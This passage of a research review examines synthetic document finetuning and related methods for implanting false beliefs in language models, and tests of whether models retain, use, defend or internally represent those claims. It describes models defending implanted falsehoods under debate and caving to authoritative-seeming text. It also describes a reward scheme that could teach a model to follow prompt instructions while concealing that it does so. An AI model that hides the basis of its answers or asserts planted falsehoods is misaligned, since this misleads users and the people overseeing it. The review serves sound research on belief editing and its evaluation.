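p("Copperton" | "The capital city of Andoria is") / p("Copperton" | "The capital city of Andoria is not").

If a model has learned the fact, the logarithm of the ratio should be well above 0. After narrative training, it was 0.003 or less in all three models tested. They had learned to produce "Copperton" after "Andoria" and "capital", and the word "not" made practically no difference. After training on the referencing text, the logarithm was between 1.6 and 3.4.

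The table gives the percentage of right answers from Llama 3 70B.

| Test | After narrative text | After referencing text |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 100 | 97.5 |
| Multiple choice | 42.5 | 100 |
| Reversal | 36.2 | 95.0 |
| Indirect reasoning | 61.0 | 94.0 |
| Two steps | 35.0 | 91.2 |

Guessing inflates the scores in the left-hand column. The multiple-choice questions in the paper's example have four options, so after the correction for guessing, a score of 42.5 corresponds to having learned only 23 per cent of the answers. The indirect questions, such as which of two cities' famous animals runs faster, have two options, so a score of 61 is close to the 50 expected from guessing.

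Ten wordings of the claim weren't enough here, and thirty weren't enough in the experiments on reversal. Variety of wording may matter less than whether the model has to use the fact to predict something else in the text. An obituary that mentions Osk's bridge while explaining why Lyon named a street after her requires this more than a tenth rewording of "Mira Osk designed the Varnholt Bridge" does.

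The negation ratio is also an easy extra check on any implanted claim. The experimenter compares the probability of "Osk" after "The designer of the Varnholt Bridge was" with its probability after "The designer of the Varnholt Bridge was not".

### Three tests on 24 false claims

Slocum and colleagues ran three tests of what they call generality, which are more demanding than the tests in this earlier work. One of the false claims they inserted is that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F rather than 350 °F.

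The downstream tasks give the model a job in which the claim matters, such as writing the code for a smart oven or a web page with a recipe. The questions about causal implications cover something the claim would affect, such as the safety rules for heat in a commercial bakery, without mentioning the claim. The Fermi estimates require rough calculations. To estimate what a bakery spends on maintenance, for example, the model has to consider how long an oven lasts, and a hotter oven wears out sooner. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, then classified each response by whether it fitted the false claim or the true one better.

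After SDF, Llama 3.3 70B used the implanted claims at a high rate. In the downstream tasks, the rate was high for every plausibility class except egregious claims, where it was lowest. The model used the claims even in tasks very unlike predicting the text of an article, such as writing code for an oven. Some claims also affected answers to distantly related questions. For example, a model trained on the inverse cube law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

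Prompting also succeeded on all three tests, but direct editing with AlphaEdit did not. AlphaEdit often inserted one aspect or consequence of a claim without the rest, perhaps partly because it requires each claim to be a single sentence.

Much of SDF's success here came from the variety of its documents, as the comparison with paraphrases showed. Training on invented chats between a user and an assistant instead of documents worked as well, provided the model learned to predict the user's messages too.

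Two features of the method may make these results look stronger than they are. First, the judge skipped ambiguous responses. A model that clearly used the claim in three responses out of ten and left the other seven ambiguous would score 100 per cent, so the score is hard to interpret without the share of responses skipped. Second, the pipeline writes the documents from a description that includes implications of the claim as well as the claim itself. If some documents discuss how hard the higher temperature is on ovens, a model can repeat this in its estimate without having worked it out. To show that the model drew the consequence itself, an experimenter would have to find and remove every passage in the documents that states it.

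### The knowing–using gap

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, avoided that problem by training only on separate facts and testing only on combinations of them. They took the facts from two databases, one biomedical and one about academic publications, and turned each fact into a question and answer. They used six models with between one and eight billion weights, which could answer at most 6 per cent of these questions before training.

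In the chaining task, a model might learn from one question that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in embryos, and from another that the drug Mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The test question asks which drug targets the genes expressed in embryos without naming IGFBP3, so the model has to supply the gene itself. In the intersection task, the model learns that the protein ALB carries each of two drugs, along with some irrelevant facts about the drugs, and then has to say which protein carries both.

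The researchers measure two things. One is the difference in accuracy at the end of training,

ΔA = A_mem − A_gen,

where A_mem is accuracy on the trained questions and A_gen is accuracy on the new ones. The other is the time lag,

ΔT = T_gen − T_mem.

T_mem is the first epoch (one pass through the training data) at which the model recalls all the facts for a question. T_gen is the epoch from which it answers the combined question correctly ten times in a row.

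To measure the lag between learning facts and chaining them, the researchers trained a separate copy of the model on the facts for each question, for 30 epochs. With low-rank adapters, the four models tested needed 10 or 11 epochs on average to learn the facts and another 5 or 6 to chain them. These lags come only from runs in which the model learned to chain the facts. In about two-thirds of the runs it never did, although it had learned the facts perfectly. Training all the weights made memorising about four times as fast, but the models answered at most 61 per cent of the chaining questions correctly.

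Models did worse when trained on 1,000 facts at once. They recalled at least 97 per cent of the facts but answered only 5 to 18 per cent of the chaining questions. Larger models did little better than small ones. Scores on the intersection task were much higher, from 77 to 98 per cent, but the model has already learned to give the correct answer when asked about either drug, so it can often succeed by repeating that answer.

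### Moving what the model has stored

A model may fail to chain two facts because it hasn't stored them in a usable form, or because the stored information doesn't reach the computation that needs it. Dai and colleagues devised a technique called self-patching to distinguish between these explanations. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and at each layer every token has a list of numbers, its hidden state, which the next layer updates. Self-patching copies a hidden state from one layer to another.

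1. The experimenters take a chaining question and find the tokens that name its starting point, such as "embryo".
2. They run the model on the question and record the hidden state of those tokens at one layer, the source.
3. They run the same question again and, at another layer, the target, overwrite the hidden state of those tokens with the recorded one.
4. They let the remaining layers finish the computation and check the answer.
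5. They repeat this for every pair of source and target layers, which makes 1,296 pairs in a model with 36 layers.

If the source and the target are the same layer, the model gives its usual answer. Causal tracing, described earlier, starts from a question the model answers correctly, but self-patching also works on questions it gets wrong. Self-patching adds no outside information, so a right answer after patching suggests that the model already contained what it needed.

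The researchers repeated the scan during training. Before a model had memorised the facts, moving its hidden states between layers rarely helped. Around the time it memorised them, moving states between some pairs of layers began to produce the right answer, although the model still failed without this patching. In runs that later succeeded, the set of helpful pairs grew until the model no longer needed patching. In the other runs, the set stopped growing before that point. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which is close to zero once the model answers the training questions correctly, so further training hardly changes the weights.

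Results from Llama 3.1 8B support this sequence. In 73 per cent of the runs that eventually succeeded, patching already restored the answer fully at the moment of memorisation for at least one pair of layers. Without patching, the model could answer at that point in only 12 per cent of those runs.

Copying a state helped most when the target layers were in the middle of the model, and the useful source layers formed an early group and a late group. It is easier to see why the late sources help. To answer the question about embryos, the middle layers need to get from "embryo" to IGFBP3 and then to the drug. If the state at "embryo" doesn't carry enough information about the gene until the late layers, the middle layers can't use it. Copying the late state back into the middle layers makes that information available there. It is less clear why copying an early state forward also helps, and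 the researchers call this result surprising.

The table shows how many chaining questions the models answered after training on 1,000 biomedical facts, in per cent.

| Model | Trained facts recalled | Chaining, unpatched | Chaining, best patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.8 | 7.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.7 | 11.4 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6 | 12.4 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.4 | 10.2 | 31.6 |
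| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.3 | 12.6 | 40.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.6 | 18.2 | 45.8 |

The last column is an upper limit, because a question counts as recovered if any pair of layers gives the right answer, and with more than a thousand attempts some answers will be right by luck. As a control, the researchers inserted the hidden state from an unrelated question, which raised Qwen2.5-3B to only 18.4 per cent. But they inserted that state only at the layer it came from, so the control had 36 attempts per question instead of 1,296.

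Other checks are more convincing. In runs where Qwen2.5-7B had memorised the facts but never learned to chain them, patching at the entity's name scored 0.64, against 0.14 at a random position. Hidden states copied from the original training question worked at mostly the same pairs of layers as those from the chaining question, which suggests that the states carry the learned fact rather than something specific to the prompt.

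The explanation also led to a remedy that needs no patching. During fine-tuning, the researchers added to the ordinary loss a second term,

‖h_mid − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖²,

where h_mid and h_late are the hidden states of the entity's name at a middle and a late layer. Training lowers this term by making the middle state more like the late one. Chaining accuracy rose from 9.6 to 18.7 per cent in Qwen2.5-3B and from 13.2 to 15.7 in Llama 3.2 3B, without any training on chaining questions. This supports the idea that information reaches the middle layers too late, but most of the gap remained.

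The models in this study were small and learned each fact from a single question, so the same gap may not exist after SDF, which uses thousands of varied documents. The experiments do show that a model can recall facts almost perfectly and still be almost unable to combine them.

### Rote learning and the choice of task

A fact that a model has learned by rote can become usable later. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) trained models on strings such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where [X] is a meaningless symbol. They used 100 such pairs for each relation and went over them up to 20 times. Then they took half the pairs and trained the model once on a meaningful question, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?", with the answer "Cody Ross".

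The test used the other half of the pairs, which the model had seen only with the meaningless string. With the trained question, the probability that Qwen2.5-1.5B assigned to the right answer rose from 0.18 to 0.79. The model also handled new wordings and questions in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. More repetition at the start improved the results. For pairs of books and authors, the model answered 35 per cent of newly worded questions correctly after three passes of rote learning and 98 per cent after twenty. After twenty passes, even a single pair with a single question was enough to reach 76 per cent.

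This seems to conflict with Allen-Zhu and Li, whose models gained little from practice on questions after training on one biography per person. The formats may explain the difference, because biographies lack the shared symbol that every rote string places between its two names. A model that learns what that symbol means can apply it to every pair.

Wu and colleagues had less success with reversal, which rose from 0 to 26 per cent for mothers and children. They leave multi-step reasoning as an open question.

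The type of training exercise also matters. In *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025) trained models on 126 facts about events of 2024, such as the Olympic Games and the fall of the Assad regime, using four formats. They then asked about each fact in new words. Models trained on questions and answers got 48 per cent right on average, compared with 32 per cent for those trained to fill in a missing word, 20 per cent for those trained to turn the facts into structured data, and 17 per cent for those trained to translate them from French. Before training, most models had scored between 5 and 10 per cent.

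Jan and colleagues attribute this to the depth of "cognitive engagement" that a task demands. A simpler explanation is that in translation the French sentence already contains the fact, so the model can lower its loss by copying from the prompt. When it has to answer a question or fill a gap, the prompt doesn't contain the missing part, so the model has to produce it from its weights.

None of the training formats got models far beyond the easier questions. For a harder test, the researchers asked people to write questions that require real understanding of the fact. Five models trained on questions and answers scored between 45 and 61 per cent on the direct questions but between 21 and 30 per cent on these.

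### Poor access or no retention

People also fail to draw consequences from what they know. A man who knows that his sister has moved to Lyon, and that Lyon is in France, may still wonder for a moment who is writing to him from France, even though he has not forgotten where she lives. Failing to use a fact on one occasion therefore does not show that a person lacks it. Most people also recite the alphabet more slowly backwards than forwards, although Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as the reversal curse.

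A model can fail to reason with an inserted claim for at least two reasons. Training may have left no state that carries the claim, or the state may exist but the model may not access it when answering the question. Several experiments separate these causes, and their results point to poor access. Wu and colleagues briefly trained their models further on other facts, which made the previously unused facts available. Dai and colleagues moved a hidden state and got the right answer. They also asked Qwen2.5-7B to write down two reasoning steps, which raised its chaining score from 12.4 to 39.0 per cent. Once the model writes out the gene, the rest of the problem becomes a direct question of the kind it was trained on.

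The reversal curse is different, since the trained models didn't favour the right name even slightly. They probably stored only a one-way association, from *Abyssal Melodies* to Hawthorne. "Poor access" therefore seems the wrong description, because it suggests that the weights contain the full claim in a form that works in both directions.

This makes failure much weaker evidence than success. If a model plans an exhibition around Osk and suggests writing to an archive in Lyon, it can evidently draw on the claim. If it leaves her out, the experimenter should ask simpler questions before concluding anything. But this report defines retention as a state that the model can draw on in new situations, so a fact that becomes usable only when a researcher copies numbers between layers has left a memory trace but probably doesn't count as retained.

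How much the difference matters depends on the developer's purpose. If the medical assistant still prescribes the obsolete drug, having the correct fact in an early layer does not help the patient. But a model's poor access to a piece of information should not reassure someone who wants to be sure the model does not contain it. Wu and colleagues showed that a small amount of further training can even give memorised pairs a new meaning. After a model had learned who was whose mother, training it on a few hostile questions led it to use the same pairs to answer who was abusing whom.

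### Use without retention

Passing these tests does not prove retention either. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, the prompted Llama wrote recipes, answered indirect questions and made estimates consistent with the false claims, even though its weights had not changed.

Models often reason better with a claim in the prompt than with one in their weights. Putting the claim in the prompt gave the best results on RippleEdits, removed the reversal curse, and still gave better results on the questions about company accounts. The tests measure what a model can do with a claim, whether the claim is in the prompt or the weights. They are evidence of retention only if the prompt contains nothing about Osk and a twin trained on Tarn gives different answers.

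Even then, a model may use a claim without taking it to be true. A novelist, for example, can work out what would follow if gravity obeyed an inverse cube law without believing that it does. The prompted models used their claims much as the SDF models did, but often gave them up when someone argued back.

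## Holding a claim under challenge, or only playing along

A model that puts a claim to use may accept the claim or may only be playing along.

Someone who accepts a claim takes it to be true and relies on it wherever it matters, while someone who plays along acts as if it were true only while the situation calls for it. A barrister may spend a day in court arguing that her client was at home on the night of a burglary. She draws conclusions from this and attacks witnesses who deny it, yet at dinner she may tell her husband that she has no idea where the client was. In court she behaves just like someone who accepts the claim, so her husband can learn more about whether she believes it by asking her at dinner than by listening to her in court all day.

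A prompted model is a useful comparison because experimenters know much of what its weights store. If a model had learned the correct law of gravity before reading a false one in its prompt, it still has the correct law stored. If such a model passes a test for whether it holds the false law, the test probably can't detect playing along. The comparison is weaker for claims about events after the knowledge cutoff, because nothing in the weights contradicts them and the model may reasonably believe the prompt.

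To make the prompted model a strong comparison, Slocum and colleagues had another model write 20 prompts for each false claim, each meant to be as convincing as possible, and used the one that produced the most belief. They also simply told the untrained model to pretend that the claim was true. The pretending model did well on open questions and multiple choice, but poorly when it was also told to scrutinise its own reasoning. Another test described situations in which a wrong answer would do real harm. For subtle claims and events before the cutoff, the pretending model now gave the false version much less often than the SDF models did, which is good evidence that the SDF models weren't merely pretending.

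Training can also produce pretence. The same researchers trained models on chats in which a system prompt (the developer's text before a conversation) labelled the claims false and instructed the model to pretend they were true. The models stopped giving the false answers when the researchers removed the system prompt for testing. The researchers suspect that this training changed only how the models role-play.

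### Distrust, critique and debate

The main robustness tests begin with an open question, such as how a vote turned out, asked without pressure. After SDF, Llama 3.3 70B mostly gave the implanted answer, though it did so least reliably for the egregious claims. The experimenters then asked the same kind of question under three kinds of pressure.

In the first, a system prompt stated that the developers had just fine-tuned the model on something false, and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered belief only slightly in the SDF models but substantially in the prompted ones. For example, Kansas voters in August 2022 rejected an amendment removing abortion protections from the state constitution, but one of the false claims was that it passed by 52 to 48 per cent. The SDF model still answered that it had passed, "according to verified information", while the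 prompted model and the directly edited model answered that voters had rejected it.

The second kind of pressure is a request for criticism. After the model answers a question, the experimenters tell it that a different model with some false beliefs wrote the answer, and ask what is wrong with it. The SDF models usually failed to find the falsehood, except in the least plausible claims. Asked about Kansas, the SDF model questioned whether a six-week abortion ban was still blocked, then repeated that the amendment had passed. Criticism substantially reduced belief in egregious claims. It worked somewhat better when the experimenters attributed the text to another model than when they told the model it had written the text itself.

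In the third test, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the implanted claim over four turns. SDF models kept defending the claim in most plausibility classes, often using details from their training documents to try to persuade Claude. Prompted models often stopped defending it.

The Kansas debate shows why this result needs careful interpretation. The opponent mostly argued that a four-point margin was too narrow to change the law at once, which has little bearing on who won the vote. The SDF model answered that high turnout in rural counties had carried the amendment. The prompted model apologised for a story that didn't "entirely add up", but kept saying that the amendment had passed. Both models were wrong about Kansas, but the SDF model handled a poor argument better.

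Egregious claims did worst overall. On a harder test, where the model reads full descriptions of the true and the false world side by side and chooses between them, neither prompting nor SDF produced much belief in these claims. Slocum and colleagues also taught some models about SDF before implanting the claims, by training them on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining it, and these models believed the claims as strongly as models without that training.

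### Thinking for longer

A model might see through a false claim if it had more time to think. To test this, the researchers implanted six claims, two each from the egregious, subtle and before-cutoff classes, in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. They lengthened the reasoning in four ways:

- by asking for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps;
- by asking for increasingly rigorous analysis;
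- by telling the model to think aloud for anything from five seconds to a full working day;
- by forcing an exact number of tokens, cutting long reasoning short and preventing short reasoning from ending.

Each time, the model was also told to consider how reliable its knowledge was and whether it contradicted other facts. None of the four methods consistently reduced belief in the implanted claims for any of the three classes. In one case, the model recalled the common advice to bake cakes at 350 °F, weighed it against the implanted 450 °F, and chose 450 °F. Models switched between the implanted claim and the true one within a single stretch of reasoning at most 10 per cent of the time. These switches were usually towards the truth on egregious claims and away from it on plausible ones.

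The experiment was a limited test of what reasoning could do, because it stopped at about 1,200 tokens (roughly two pages of text), beyond which the model only repeated itself. Reasoning also adds no evidence, so it can expose a false claim only if the model has already learned something that conflicts with the claim and recalls it. A model trained on documents saying that Mira Osk designed the Varnholt Bridge has learned nothing that conflicts with them, so longer reasoning would not expose the claim as false.

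### What the gravity model believes

One of the SDF models learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used that law to solve physics problems, but when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly called the law false.

In the physics problems, the model used the inverse cube law when nobody raised a doubt. Unlike the prompted models, it had not been told to pretend, so its answers there don't suggest that it was playing along with a law it never believed.

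Perhaps the model did believe the inserted law, and the request for criticism misled it. Anyone told that a page of physics contains an error will look for the most suspicious sentence, and may pick one they believed a minute earlier. An experimenter could check this by attaching the same request to a text with the correct inverse square law. If the model rejects that law too, its criticism shows how readily it goes along with an accusation, and little about what it believes about gravity.

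A third possibility is that the model has no single set of beliefs. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) discusses a proposal by Jacob Andreas that language models simulate the many people who wrote their training text, and that beliefs belong only to the writer a model is currently simulating. On this view, the gravity model writes as a physicist from the false world when it solves a problem, and as a sceptical reviewer when it criticises a text. Hase and colleagues add that later training, which rewards truthful and consistent answers, may give a model beliefs of its own, but that nobody knows to what extent it does.

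People can be divided in a similar way. A man who has just moved house may drive to his old address after work, even though he would give the new one if asked. We say he believes he lives at the new address because he turns the car round once he notices the conflict. So it matters which law the gravity model gives up when it is presented with both. The side-by-side comparison comes close to testing this, and belief in egregious claims was low there. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that the model would keep the older law.

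The model has retained the inverse cube law and uses it by default until something prompts it to check. By the definitions above, it doesn't accept the law, because it relies on the law in some situations and rejects it in others, but it isn't playing along either.

### Training a model to believe its prompt

SDF needs a new training run for every set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid this with prompt-conditioned SDF, which trains one model to believe whatever claim appears in a marked place in its prompt.

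1. For each of many false claims, a language model writes a few hundred documents that treat the claim as true.
2. Each training example puts the claim inside a "facts" tag in the system prompt, followed by one of its documents. The loss covers only the document, so the model learns to write as if the tagged claim were true.
3. For testing, the experimenters put a claim that the model has never met in the tag, and use the model as an ordinary chat assistant.

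Some of the training tags contain true claims, so that the model doesn't learn to treat the tag as a sign that what follows is false. The researchers also add ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant claim, paired with the original model's answers. Without these, the model tended to mention the tag and drift from its normal behaviour.

Training changes the weights so that the model tends to rely on the tag, but the tagged claim is only in the prompt and disappears with it. Even if the method worked completely, the model would not have retained the claim. Going along with a claim in the prompt is the standard case of playing along, and the method matters here because it aims to turn that into acceptance.

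To distinguish belief from playing along, the researchers count an answer as belief only if the model acts on the claim and never cites the tag or the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. A model that writes "the provided facts state that" before using the claim fails. The rule makes sense for general knowledge, since people don't cite their instructions when they mention the capital of France. It is harsher on recent news, because someone who accepts a report may still say where she read it. Claims about events after the cutoff did worse than ordinary SDF on every test because the model attributed them to the prompt.

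On simple questions about unseen claims, Qwen3-8B's belief rate rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of claims added roughly the same amount. Elsewhere the paper counts only answers that don't cite the prompt and reports about 0.54 for 100 claims and 0.76 for 4,000, so the 0.65 and 0.86 may include some answers that do cite it. Adding documents about each claim helped much less, with an increase from 100 to 500 documents per claim raising the rate only from 0.28 to 0.32 when training on 40 claims.

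For claims that conflict with earlier training, the model used the tagged claim in rough estimates and questions about consequences nearly as often as a model trained by SDF on that claim alone. In practical tasks, it cited the prompt far more often than the SDF model did. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, had mostly learned to follow the tag. It acted on the tagged claims about 90 per cent of the time, but in at most 20 per cent of cases it did so without citing the prompt.

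Some questions also make it easy for the model to play along. One tag contained the false claim that Mark Zuckerberg invented Python in 2015, and the question asked how many years separated the founding of Facebook from the creation of Python, "based on this account". The model reasoned from "the given account" and answered 11. The judge counted this as belief without citation, although a model that didn't believe the claim could have given the same answer.

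Prompt-conditioned SDF did less well when the model was challenged. The experimenters asked the model about a claim, told it that reliable sources disagreed, then said that they had checked authoritative references and that it should correct itself. They counted the claim as held only if the model asserted it at the start and after both rebuttals. Prompt-conditioned SDF did better than prompting the original model but clearly worse than ordinary SDF. It also did worse than ordinary SDF in every class on questions that assumed the true version. For example, if a model has a false claim about Tom Hanks's retirement in its tag and is asked which film projects he has lined up, it has to contradict the question to maintain the claim.

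### Rewarding the model for passing

Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to train the model directly on their own criterion. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it treated the claim as true and never named the prompt as its source, and 0 otherwise. Afterwards, the model cited the prompt less and matched ordinary SDF on some tests.

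The researchers warn that this makes the measure harder to trust. Before the reward, if a model treated the tagged claim as an instruction, its reasoning often showed this, so an answer that didn't mention the tag was some evidence of belief. The reward favours leaving the tag out, which a model can learn to do either by coming to accept the claim or by still following the tag without saying so. Both changes raise the score, and the second may be easier to learn.

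Tests that played no part in the training help a little. The rewarded model also held to its claims better when challenged, although it was rewarded only for single answers. But the training rewarded asserting the claim, so the model may have learned to keep asserting it. On questions that assumed the true version, it did slightly worse than before. The researchers therefore also examined the model's internal activity with the Jacobian lens. They do not claim that the model believes a tagged claim about its own situation, such as whether someone is testing it.

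Ordinary SDF has a milder form of this problem. Slocum and colleagues tried variations of each method and reported the best they found. Selecting a recipe by its score can also favour whatever raises that score, though far less strongly than rewarding individual answers does.

### When a believer should give way

A more basic objection to treating firmness as a sign of knowledge is that a rational person gives up a claim when the evidence against it is good enough. A model that maintains that the Kansas amendment passed, whatever anyone shows it, may be dogmatic. Its firmness is still some evidence of belief, since dogmatists believe what they say. But it is weaker evidence of knowledge, because a belief that no evidence could change would survive even if it were false.

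Hase and colleagues take Bayesian probability as the standard for how far a belief should move. For two competing claims A and B and a piece of evidence E,

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)].

The new odds of claim A over claim B are the old odds multiplied by the probability of the evidence if A is true, divided by its probability if B is true. Suppose a model puts the odds at 99 to 1 that Osk, not Ilse Tarn, designed the Varnholt Bridge. It then reads an archive record naming Tarn, which is 20 times as likely to exist if Tarn was the designer. The odds fall to about 5 to 1, so the model should still answer "Osk", but with less confidence. A second, independent record of the same quality brings the odds to about 1 to 4, and the model should change its answer. If a user asks "Are you sure?" and would be equally likely to ask whichever of the two was the designer,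 the odds should not change.

Holding firm can thus be rational or dogmatic, depending on the starting odds and on what else the believer accepts. Hase and colleagues illustrate the role of other beliefs with Carl Hempel's raven paradox. A green apple is neither black nor a raven, so in principle it supports the claim that all ravens are black. The strength of that support depends on how many unseen objects there are. If the apple is the last unseen object, it settles the matter, but if there are billions, it adds almost no support. Two rational people can therefore draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and nobody can call a model's conclusion irrational without knowing its background beliefs.

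SDF teaches a model background beliefs along with the claim. A model that has learned about Fibonacci trading, for example, has also learned about a fabricated Oxford analysis of 14 million trades. That analysis, if believed, is a good reason to discount one sceptical user, so the model's firmness may be a sensible response to the evidence it was given.

There is also no agreement on what developers should want. Hase and colleagues point out that developers want a model to accept a trusted correction, however surprising, and to resist a user who insists on a falsehood. Tests of edited models seldom specify which of these cases they present.

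To get an exact standard, the researchers built a small artificial world from Wikidata, a public database, in which a person's school affects his probable occupation. They trained a model with 83 million weights on sentences about this world, and calculated what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would conclude from the same sentences. Then they edited a person's school, treating the edit as evidence of a stated strength. The model learned the new school every time. When the new school should also have changed the person's most probable occupation, the model gave the right occupation in only 1 per cent of cases. A model this small reveals little about large ones, but the method shows that a test of rational revision needs a stated strength for the evidence and a calculated answer to compare with the model's.

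### Telling evidence from pressure

The SDF models' belief in an implanted claim fell substantially when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true version. Arguments had much less effect. When shown that an implanted claim contradicted other facts about the world, the models often replied that the matter required "a nuanced understanding" and kept the claim.

Slocum and colleagues also gave the untrained model a search result supporting the false version. For most classes, it moved about as far towards the falsehood as the SDF models had moved towards the truth. The models therefore seem to follow whatever authoritative text they have just read, rather than showing a reasonable preference for documents over rhetoric. A better test would vary the quality of the evidence separately from how forcefully someone presents it.

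The table sets out such a test for a model trained on Osk, with the behaviour to expect from three kinds of believer.

| What the model meets | Rational | Dogmatic | Compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user insists five times that Osk is wrong, without giving a reason | Keeps Osk | Keeps Osk | Drops Osk |
| A user mentions one archive record naming Tarn, without insisting | Keeps Osk, less confidently | Keeps Osk | Drops Osk |
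| Several independent records name Tarn | Changes to Tarn | Keeps Osk | Drops Osk |
| An anonymous page with obvious errors names Tarn | Hardly moves | Keeps Osk | Drops Osk |

The experimenter would record the odds the model gives to Osk before and after each condition, because the model can lose some confidence without changing its answer. She should run the same conditions on an obscure bridge that the model learned about in pre-training. If the model gives way just as easily there, the weakness is general and doesn't show that the implanted claim is shallow. She can also test a twin trained on Tarn, since the records that count against Osk should raise the odds the twin gives to Tarn.

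Insistence is hard to separate completely from evidence. In Sutradhar and Roger's push-back test, the user says they have checked authoritative references. If the user is honest, that report is evidence, and a model that gives way may be behaving rationally. The insistent user in the first row should therefore claim no research or expertise.

A rational model would eventually fail the usual robustness tests on a false claim, because it would abandon the claim when shown good evidence. Slocum and colleagues advise that developers who want an implanted falsehood to last should keep the deployed model away from detailed evidence against it, especially if the model can search the web.

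## Whether the model represents the claim as true

Training can teach a model to defend a claim without changing whether it represents the claim as true. Economists encourage people to report what they really expect by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't collect payment and may not be motivated by it. Researchers can, however, read and alter every number a model computes while producing an answer, which nobody can do with a person. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) therefore propose looking inside the model for a representation that distinguishes sentences it takes to be true from those it takes to be false, and that helps determine what it writes.

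### How a truth probe works

Activations are the numbers in the hidden states described earlier. Unlike the weights, they change with every token. Llama 3.3 70B computes 8,192 of them for every token at each of its 80 layers. Each layer passes information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations at the last token of a sentence can reflect the whole sentence.

A truth probe is a simple classifier that estimates from these activations whether the sentence is true. It never receives the words. Most probes use logistic regression,

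p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w · h + b.

Here h is the list of activations at one token and one layer, w is a list of coefficients of the same length, and b is a single number. Researchers run the model on statements whose truth they already know, record h for each, and choose w and b to make

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

as small as possible, where y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The model itself doesn't change. In geometrical terms, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far a sentence lies along it.

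Suppose a model had only two activations, and fitting the probe gave w = (2, −1) and b = −1. The activations in the table are invented.

| Statement | h | z | p(true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Paris is the capital of Italy | (0.5, 2) | −2 | 0.12 |
| Mira Osk designed the Varnholt Bridge, before fine-tuning | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Mira Osk designed the Varnholt Bridge, after fine-tuning | (2, 0.5) | 2.5 | 0.92 |

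The probe's training data contained no statements about bridges, so the rise from 0.50 to 0.92 suggests that fine-tuning made the model represent the sentence about Osk more like sentences it represents as true. But the probe may be detecting a property other than truth. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that statements whose truth is settled also tend to be easy to verify online and accepted by most Westerners, and a probe trained on such statements could pick up either property. For Osk, the property most likely to be mistaken for truth is familiarity, because a model trained on thousands of examples that pair two names may represent the pairing much as it represents well-known truths.

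### A probe trained on general knowledge

Slocum and colleagues trained a probe of this kind on 200 statements from DBpedia. Each statement described something, such as a Colombian airline, offered two categories it might belong to, and ended with one of them as the answer. The answer was correct in half of the statements. The researchers used the activations at the final token from layer 35 of the edited Llama model, and checked that the probe also worked on other collections of simple true and false statements.

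They then tested each implanted claim with 40 two-option questions. Filling in each option as the answer gives two statements per question, for example that gravity follows an inverse square law and that it follows an inverse cube law. They counted a question as showing implanted belief only if the probe classed the false statement as true and the true one as false. A probe that classed statements at random would do this a quarter of the time.

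After SDF, the rate was high for most claims and lower for the most egregious ones. Training had apparently changed how the model represented both versions, since the same probe that classified ordinary truths as true now classified the correct version as false.

The result is harder to interpret because prompting also produced a high rate, even though prompted models often gave up their claims when someone argued back. Perhaps a prompted model represents the claim as true until someone challenges it. In support of this, the robustness tests' warning about false fine-tuning lowered the probe's reading more after prompting than after SDF.

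The probe may instead have been detecting something closer to whether an answer was the expected one in that context. Every statement it was fitted to ended in an answer, and the right answer was usually the one Llama would have given. The inverse cube answer is also the expected one when a model is only prompted to act as if the claim were true. When the researchers applied the probe to chats in which an assistant asserted the claim in ordinary sentences, the rate after SDF was more moderate. But the untrained model also scored high on these chats, so the probe seems to work less well outside multiple choice.

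### A probe that looks for implanted falsehoods

The general-knowledge probe was not trained on implanted falsehoods, so it could not learn what they have in common. Slocum and colleagues ran a stricter test with a probe that was trained on them. To save computing time, they used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained one copy on 40 claims at once, 20 false and 20 true, with the usual number of synthetic documents for each. They also included 20 subjects on which the model received no new documents.

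| Subjects | What the synthetic documents state | What the probe should class as true |
|---|---|---|
| 20 implanted falsehoods | The false version | The true version, against the documents |
| 20 implanted truths | The true version | The true version, as in the documents |
| 20 untouched subjects | Nothing | The true version |

The probe was trained on layer 15 activations for 59 of the 60 subjects and tested on the remaining one, and this was repeated for each subject. To succeed, it had to use a single direction to classify implanted falsehoods as false and truths as true on the held-out subject.

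The probe classed most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but it classed all the after-cutoff events and three of the five before-cutoff events as true. So for most claims, the model still represented implanted falsehoods differently from truths, although the general-knowledge probe had not detected the difference.

The implanted truths block a shortcut. Without them, every claim from synthetic documents is false, so a probe could classify all 40 remaining subjects correctly just by detecting that the model had recently learned a claim from such documents. With them, the same shortcut would misclassify 20 of the 60 subjects. When Slocum and colleagues removed the implanted truths, the probe got better at identifying the before-cutoff events as false, although two of them still passed as true to a substantial degree. The improvement shows that SDF leaves a mark of its own, which the probe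 used when the data allowed, but the after-cutoff events still passed as true.

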